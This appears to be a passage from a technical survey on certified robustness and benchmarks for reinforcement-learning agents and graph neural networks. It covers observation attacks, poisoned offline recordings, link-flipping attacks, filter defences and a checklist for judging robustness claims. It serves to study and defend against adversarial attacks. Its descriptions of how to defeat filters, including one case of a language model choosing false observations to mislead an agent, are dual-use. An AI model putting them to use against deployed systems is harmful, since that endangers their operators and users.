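Adding noise after training reduced RADIAL's score by two thirds and brought almost no benefit under attack. The denoiser eliminates this loss. On Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered S-DQN's score only from 34.0 to 32.0, while the version that accounts for the noise lowered it to 6.6. Earlier tests therefore overestimated how safe smoothed agents were.

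Most of these results lie well outside what the certificates can guarantee. A change of 0.05 to every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame is a Euclidean distance of 4.2, about 16 times the radius in the first worked example. The printed patches that mislead robots are larger still. Opponents that make a victim fall over don't falsify its observations, so a certificate for small changes to observations doesn't cover them.

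*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAMP, a training method meant to raise the certified return itself. It trains a DQN agent to widen the gap between its two highest Q-values on noisy observations. Adding this aim directly to ordinary training made the Q-values too high, so CAMP uses two networks. A reference network learns the Q-values, and the agent's network imitates the reference network's choices while widening the gap.

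CAMP doubled the certified return compared with ordinary training on noisy observations, in a version of Cartpole that shows the agent five frames at once. This result was for attack budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, with noise of 0.4. The gains on three Atari games were smaller, and training with CAMP took about twice as long on most tasks.

When attacked, agents still scored above their certificates. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their attacks, which use the budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps that matter most. CAMP raises the certificate, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap a stronger attack would close. CAMP also does not make every action safe. Over 10,000 games of Cartpole, the smallest difference between the top two Q-values was never more than about 0.0002, so there are always states where a tiny perturbation could change the action.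 That may do little harm if the two actions are about equally good.

### Voting against poisoned recordings

Noise on observations does not protect an agent that learned from corrupted data. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies agents that learn offline, from stored recordings of earlier episodes. It splits the recordings into separate groups, trains one policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. A recording's content determines its group, so altering one recording can't move the others.

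Suppose 50 policies, each trained on a separate group of recordings, vote on whether a car should brake, and 33 say brake while 17 say accelerate. Adding or removing one recording affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Seven changes could make the vote 26 to 24, and the car would still brake. Eight could produce a tie. Replacing a recording counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups. The attacker can put anything into a recording, including false states, actions and rewards.

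COPA can also add up votes from the last few steps. This raised the number of changes it could tolerate on Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same for a while, but often lowered it on Breakout and a highway-driving task. To bound the return, COPA uses a search like CROP's, which again assumes a deterministic environment. Splitting the recordings into more groups generally let COPA tolerate more poisoned ones, but left each policy with less data to learn from. Wu and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can alter many recordings or the training algorithm. An attacker who controlled the simulator that produced the recordings could alter all of them.

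### Noise for graphs

Gaussian noise does not suit a graph, because a link is either present or absent. Links can be flipped at random instead, but flipping every pair of nodes with the same probability adds too many false links. If the top answer has a probability of 0.9, certifying it against even one changed link requires a flip probability above one sixth. On Cora, which has 5,429 real links, that would add about 610,000 false ones.

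*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski et al., 2020) therefore uses a low probability $p_+$ of adding a missing link and a higher probability $p_-$ of deleting an existing one. With $p_+ = 0.001$ and $p_- = 0.6$, a noisy copy of Cora has about 3,700 false links and keeps about 2,200 real ones.

Suppose the attacker adds one link. In the worst case, the network gives the top answer only on copies where this link is absent. Such copies make up $1 - p_+$ of all copies before the attack and $p_-$ afterwards. The probability of the top answer can therefore fall from 0.9 to

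$$0.9 \times \frac{p_-}{1-p_+} = 0.9 \times \frac{0.6}{0.999} \approx 0.54$$

The next table extends this calculation to more changes. The prediction is certified as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

| Changed links | Lowest probability after additions | After deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

With these rates, the certificate covers three deletions but only one addition, although most harmful changes in the attacks on graphs were additions. The noise also removes more than half of the real links, so the network has to classify nodes well from a badly damaged graph. But each noisy copy can be used to classify every node, so the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of predictions.

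A certificate guarantees only that a prediction stays the same. Gosch and colleagues found that changes to a graph can alter the correct answer, so a certificate that covers such changes guarantees a prediction that has become wrong.

### Bounds computed through the network

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gives a guarantee without sampling. It computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead under any attack that flips a limited number of binary features near a node. The network replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes this bound hard to compute, so the paper uses a convex relaxation that allows this step to output any value within a triangle containing the true values. For example, if the input lies between −1 and 3, an input of 1 may produce any output from 1 to 1.5, although the true output is 1.

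This relaxation makes finding the worst attack a linear problem that can be solved efficiently. The relaxed attacker has more freedom than a real one, so if the correct class still scores highest, the prediction is certified. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive unless the attack found also works on the real network. Training with these bounds made GCNs much more robust with little loss of accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues, who train agents with similar bounds, avoid calling such training a "certified defence" because it doesn't certify predictions on unseen inputs, each of which needs its own calculation. The limit behind GCORN applies to expected robustness, which can be high even if one rare change is disastrous, so it is not a certificate in this sense.

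In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) used MDPs to analyse changes to links in models that spread class scores along the paths of a random walker. The walker's current node is the state, the attacker's choice of links at that node is the action, and the reward reflects the lead of a wrong class over the right one. When each node has its own budget, a standard algorithm for solving MDPs finds the worst attack exactly. A single budget for the whole graph makes the problem much harder, so they had to relax it.

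### Many nodes under one budget

All the predictions come from one graph, so an attacker has to divide the budget between them. Certifying nodes one at a time instead assumes that the attacker can build a different graph for each node. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) accounted for the shared graph in *Collective Robustness Certificates*.

Suppose 100 nodes are each certified against one change but not two, and an attacker can make ten changes. Taken separately, the certificates guarantee nothing, because each covers only one change. But a graph network with few layers passes information only a few links away, so each change can reach only a limited number of nodes. If that limit is five, ten changes reach nodes at most 50 times in total. The attacker has to reach a node at least twice to change its prediction, so at most 25 predictions can change and at least 75 are safe.

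On Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. The model was the same, so the earlier figure had greatly understated its robustness. But the collective certificate doesn't show which nodes are safe, so it is of little use to someone worried about one particular account.

### Exact certificates for poisoned labels

Robustness to poisoned labels is harder to certify because each false label changes the trained weights, and the defender can't retrain the network for every possible combination of false labels. With 100 training labels in two classes, there are about 75 million ways to flip five of them.

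In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2025) derived exact guarantees against label flipping for very wide networks. As a network's layers become wider, its training approaches a process described by the neural tangent kernel, a fixed table of similarities between nodes. They used this to express training and the attack as one optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each label. Solving it shows whether any permitted set of flips changes a prediction and, if so, which set does, so there is no gap between the certificate and the best attack. They also found that at intermediate budgets, flipping more labels does little further damage.

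The result is exact only for the idealised wide network, and an ordinary GCN may behave somewhat differently. Problems with many yes-or-no variables can take very long to solve, so the method suits graphs with few labelled nodes.

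## How attacks and defences fare in standardised tests

Different teams have measured very different scores for the same method, as with WocaR and TrojDRL, so comparing results from separate papers is an unreliable way to judge which method is better. Three benchmarks published in 2026 made comparisons fairer by rerunning many attacks and defences under shared conditions, but none used the strongest known kinds of attack.

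### Trained agents under changed physics

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust training methods with 6 standard ones. Some learn online, by acting in a simulator, and the rest learn offline, from recordings. Chen's team used each method to train agents from five random seeds, then froze the agents and ran them under 220 altered conditions. The tasks covered walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. On the walking tasks, for example, the tests multiplied gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest level and by 0.6 or 1.4 at the most severe.

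To average over different tasks, they converted each return $R$ into a score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50.

The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups did worse as conditions became harsher. Part of this lead comes from the base algorithms, because many robust methods build on a strong standard one. To separate out this effect, the table also compares methods with their own base algorithms where the benchmark included them.

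| Type of robust method | Lead over the average of the standard methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Methods in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the agent learns (such as ATLA) | 9.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Online, changes the training environment (such as RARL) | 9.6 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changes how the agent learns | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Offline, alters or extends the recordings | 7.6 | −0.1 | 1 |
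| Offline, generates future steps with a learned model | 9.8 | 2.5 | 3 |

The last type has the largest lead in the first column, but its gain over its own base algorithm has a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9, so it could be zero. The online gains are clearer, though not all of them come from robust training. ATLA trained for about 5 million steps, as in its original paper, while PPO, its base algorithm, trained for 2 million. On the walking tasks, domain randomisation had the advantage that its training range included the mildest test conditions. It trained with gravity, body dimensions and motor strength varying by up to 10%, and the tests changed the same three properties.

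The type of disturbance a method was designed for only partly predicted where it did best. In a second set of 44 conditions, all on Hopper, Chen's team disturbed one part of the system at a time. Among the online methods, a version of ATLA with a smoothness penalty and memory, designed for false observations, led on both false observations and altered actions. Domain randomisation, designed for changed dynamics, led on both changed dynamics and delays. RARL was also designed for changed dynamics but did not lead. Among the offline methods, the leader varied with the type of disturbance.

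Combined disturbances brought the strongest online and offline methods below half their normal scores. On Hopper, Chen's team changed friction, weight and motor strength, pushed the robot, and made its commands noisy and late. Delaying the commands by only 8 to 16 milliseconds, with no other disturbance, lowered the score by about two thirds. In the other combined test, a robot arm had to push an object, and the arm's links could weigh anything from 3% of normal to 32 times normal. Part of the loss there may be unavoidable, because it is unclear how well any controller could cope with such a range of weights.

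An agent can also score highly on a task while behaving unsafely. On a simulated drawer-opening task, an agent trained with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of one trained with SPiDR, a method that also limits unsafe behaviour. But the strain on the robot's joints stayed within the permitted limit in 84% of the SPiDR agent's episodes and in none of the other agent's.

### Random disturbance and deliberate attack

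Only 8 of RobustRLlib's 220 main conditions are designed to work against the agent. All 8 distort its actions in a maze by a fixed rule, such as rotating every movement by 70 degrees. The 44 conditions on Hopper include a gradient attack on observations, which searches for the reading that changes the agent's action most. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, an attack of that kind barely affected an agent that failed against a learned attacker. RobustRLlib has no learned attackers, so its rankings give little information about security, though they are useful to someone worried about an inaccurate simulator. The scores are also averages, so an agent can score well overall and still fail completely in one condition, which an attacker could choose.

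An earlier benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), contains more than 60 tasks in which a user can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. In one test, a language model received the task description, current state and reward, then chose false observations for a PPO agent on Ant. The agent lost more reward than it did under uniform random noise in the same range, and its losses grew when the language model intervened every 100 steps instead of every 500. The language model had not been trained to attack this agent, so an adversary trained to do so would probably do more harm.

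Most of their other tests used random noise. On HalfCheetah, performance fell faster as noise increased if the agent had trained without it. A claim that an agent tolerates noise therefore means little unless readers know whether the agent trained with the same noise.

### Filters that do more harm than the attacks

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested attacks against defences that filter each observation before the agent acts on it. Such filters are attractive because an operator can add them to a trained agent without retraining it. Mohan's team trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two simple tasks: landing a simulated spacecraft, with 8 numbers per observation, and driving on a highway, with 25.

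Six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence) give 192 combinations. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the most influential readings. The published results cover seven of the eight defence conditions.

For each combination, Mohan and colleagues plotted the return against attack sizes from 0 to 0.05 and divided the area under the curve by the area for the unattacked agent. A score of 1 means no loss of return. This measure is lenient, because an agent whose return stayed intact up to a size of 0.025 and then fell steadily to zero at 0.05 would still score 0.75. The table shows selected results. Scores below zero mean the return was mostly negative.

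| Agent and attack | No filter | Average of last 3 readings | Coarse rounding | Clipping outliers | Replacing suspicious readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

PGD did not lower the SAC agent's score on the highway, but two of the filters cut it by at least 70%. One of them replaces any suspicious reading with the last one it accepted, so the agent may be acting on old information. Averaging was the most reliable filter on the lander, but it nearly halved the SAC agent's score on the highway, even though the abstract of *RoAd-RL* describes its performance as consistently strong. A likely reason for the drop is that an average lags behind a moving object. If a car's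 last three positions were 10, 12 and 14 metres, the filter outputs 12, which is where the car was one step earlier.

The evidence that filters can do harm is convincing, because a stronger attack would not improve these filters' results. The evidence that averaging helps is weaker, because RoAd-RL applies each attack before the filter and computes it from the policy's gradient alone, without accounting for the filter. An attacker who knew about the averaging could shift three readings in a row by the same amount, and the average would then contain the full shift.

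Other details also suggest that the attacks were weak. PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM, but it did less damage to the DQN agent on the lander (0.85 against 0.79). PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could use the whole budget only if every step went in the same direction. The budget limited the change to each number in the observation for DQN and PPO, but it limited the total (Euclidean) change for SAC. Spread evenly over the highway task's 25 numbers, a total of 0.05 allows a change of only 0.01 per number. The SAC agent's apparent immunity to attack may therefore come partly from a smaller budget.

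The PPO results are hard to interpret. On the lander, the PPO agent had learned poorly, with a best average reward of 122 compared with 273 for DQN, and its score rose to 1.47 under JSMA. On the highway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every filter. An agent that took the same action whatever it observed would produce that result, even if it drove badly.

*RoAd-RL* did not test adversarially trained agents, certified defences or learned attackers, so it doesn't show how filters compare with the better defences for agents.

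### Graph attacks under equal conditions

The graph benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is much larger. It tested seven attacks against four ordinary graph networks and nine defended ones on six graphs, in 453,461 training runs. Of these, 354,501 were used to tune the models' settings, a step that many earlier papers had skipped although an operator would normally tune a model before using it. Tuning changed the attacks' success rates by between −16 and +19 percentage points, and by about 5 on average. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally easier to fool.

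The choice of target nodes mattered even more. Most papers copy the selection from the Nettack experiments, which takes the 10 nodes the model classifies most confidently, the 10 it only just gets right, and 20 at random. This selection includes few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the 10 nodes with the most links and the 10 with the fewest. Also selecting targets by their number of links lowered success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average. On the three citation graphs, the attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. The next table gives average success rates for three of the strongest attacks on undefended models.

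| Links of the target | Cora (%) | Citeseer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

For these figures, Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five changes per target, however many links the target had. In earlier tests, where the limit grew with the number of links, Nettack fooled models on well-connected targets too. A well-connected account is therefore safer only if the attacker can't add many fake links.

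One of the seven attacks was a deliberately naive baseline that adds or removes a link with equal probability. To add one, it connects the target to the node with the most links in a random sample. To remove one, it uses a simple score based on the features around each neighbour.

Against defended models on the citation graphs, this nearly random baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. It did best against GRAND, coming first in 26 of 30 settings. The optimised attacks computed their changes on an undefended surrogate, and those changes evidently transferred badly to some of the defended models. When a nearly random attack beats an optimised one, the optimised attack is far from the worst case, and the defence's score against it overstates its robustness.

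Attack rankings also changed with the type of graph. Nettack had an average rank of 1.64 out of 7 against undefended models on the citation graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a class, but 5.48 on graphs where they tend to differ. Most attacks also failed to scale. On a graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven finished within the 120-hour limit:

- SGA, which searches only a small part of the graph around the target, fooled a GCN on 58.7% of targets with five changes.
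- PR-BCD reached 39.3% with the same budget.
- The naive baseline reached 36.7%.

GNNGuard, which gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours, was the best defence on the citation graphs. With one changed link, the attacks fooled it on about 5% of targets in evasion tests and 6% in poisoning tests. But Ngo and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the defence, and left out attacks designed to defeat a particular mechanism. They did aim PR-BCD directly at two defended models and found little difference, but PR-BCD is a general attack that isn't built around a particular defence. GNNGuard's good scores therefore don't show that it would withstand custom attacks, which removed most of the benefit of such defences in the earlier study.

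On a graph called Chameleon, no attack on GNNGuard succeeded at any budget. GNNGuard had deleted every link in the graph, so changing the links could not affect its predictions. The success rate counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not measure how many other nodes the model got wrong.

### Checking a claim of robustness

The problems in these benchmarks suggest some questions to ask about any new result:

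1. Did the attacker know about the defence and design the attack around it? If not, the result covers only uninformed attackers.
2. Were the disturbances deliberate? Tests with noise or altered gravity are useful for robots that leave the simulator, but they are not tests of security.
3. Is there a worst score as well as an average, and does it cover attackers trained in several different ways?
4. Do the attacks behave sensibly? An elaborate attack should beat a naive one, and the victim should not do better when attacked.
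5. How good is the defended model when nobody attacks it, and does it beat a simple alternative, such as a classifier that ignores the graph?
6. Did the defence and its rivals get equal tuning and training time, and did any of them train on the test conditions?
7. Which targets did the attacker choose, and did the budget grow with the number of links?
8. Is the improvement larger than the variation between training runs?
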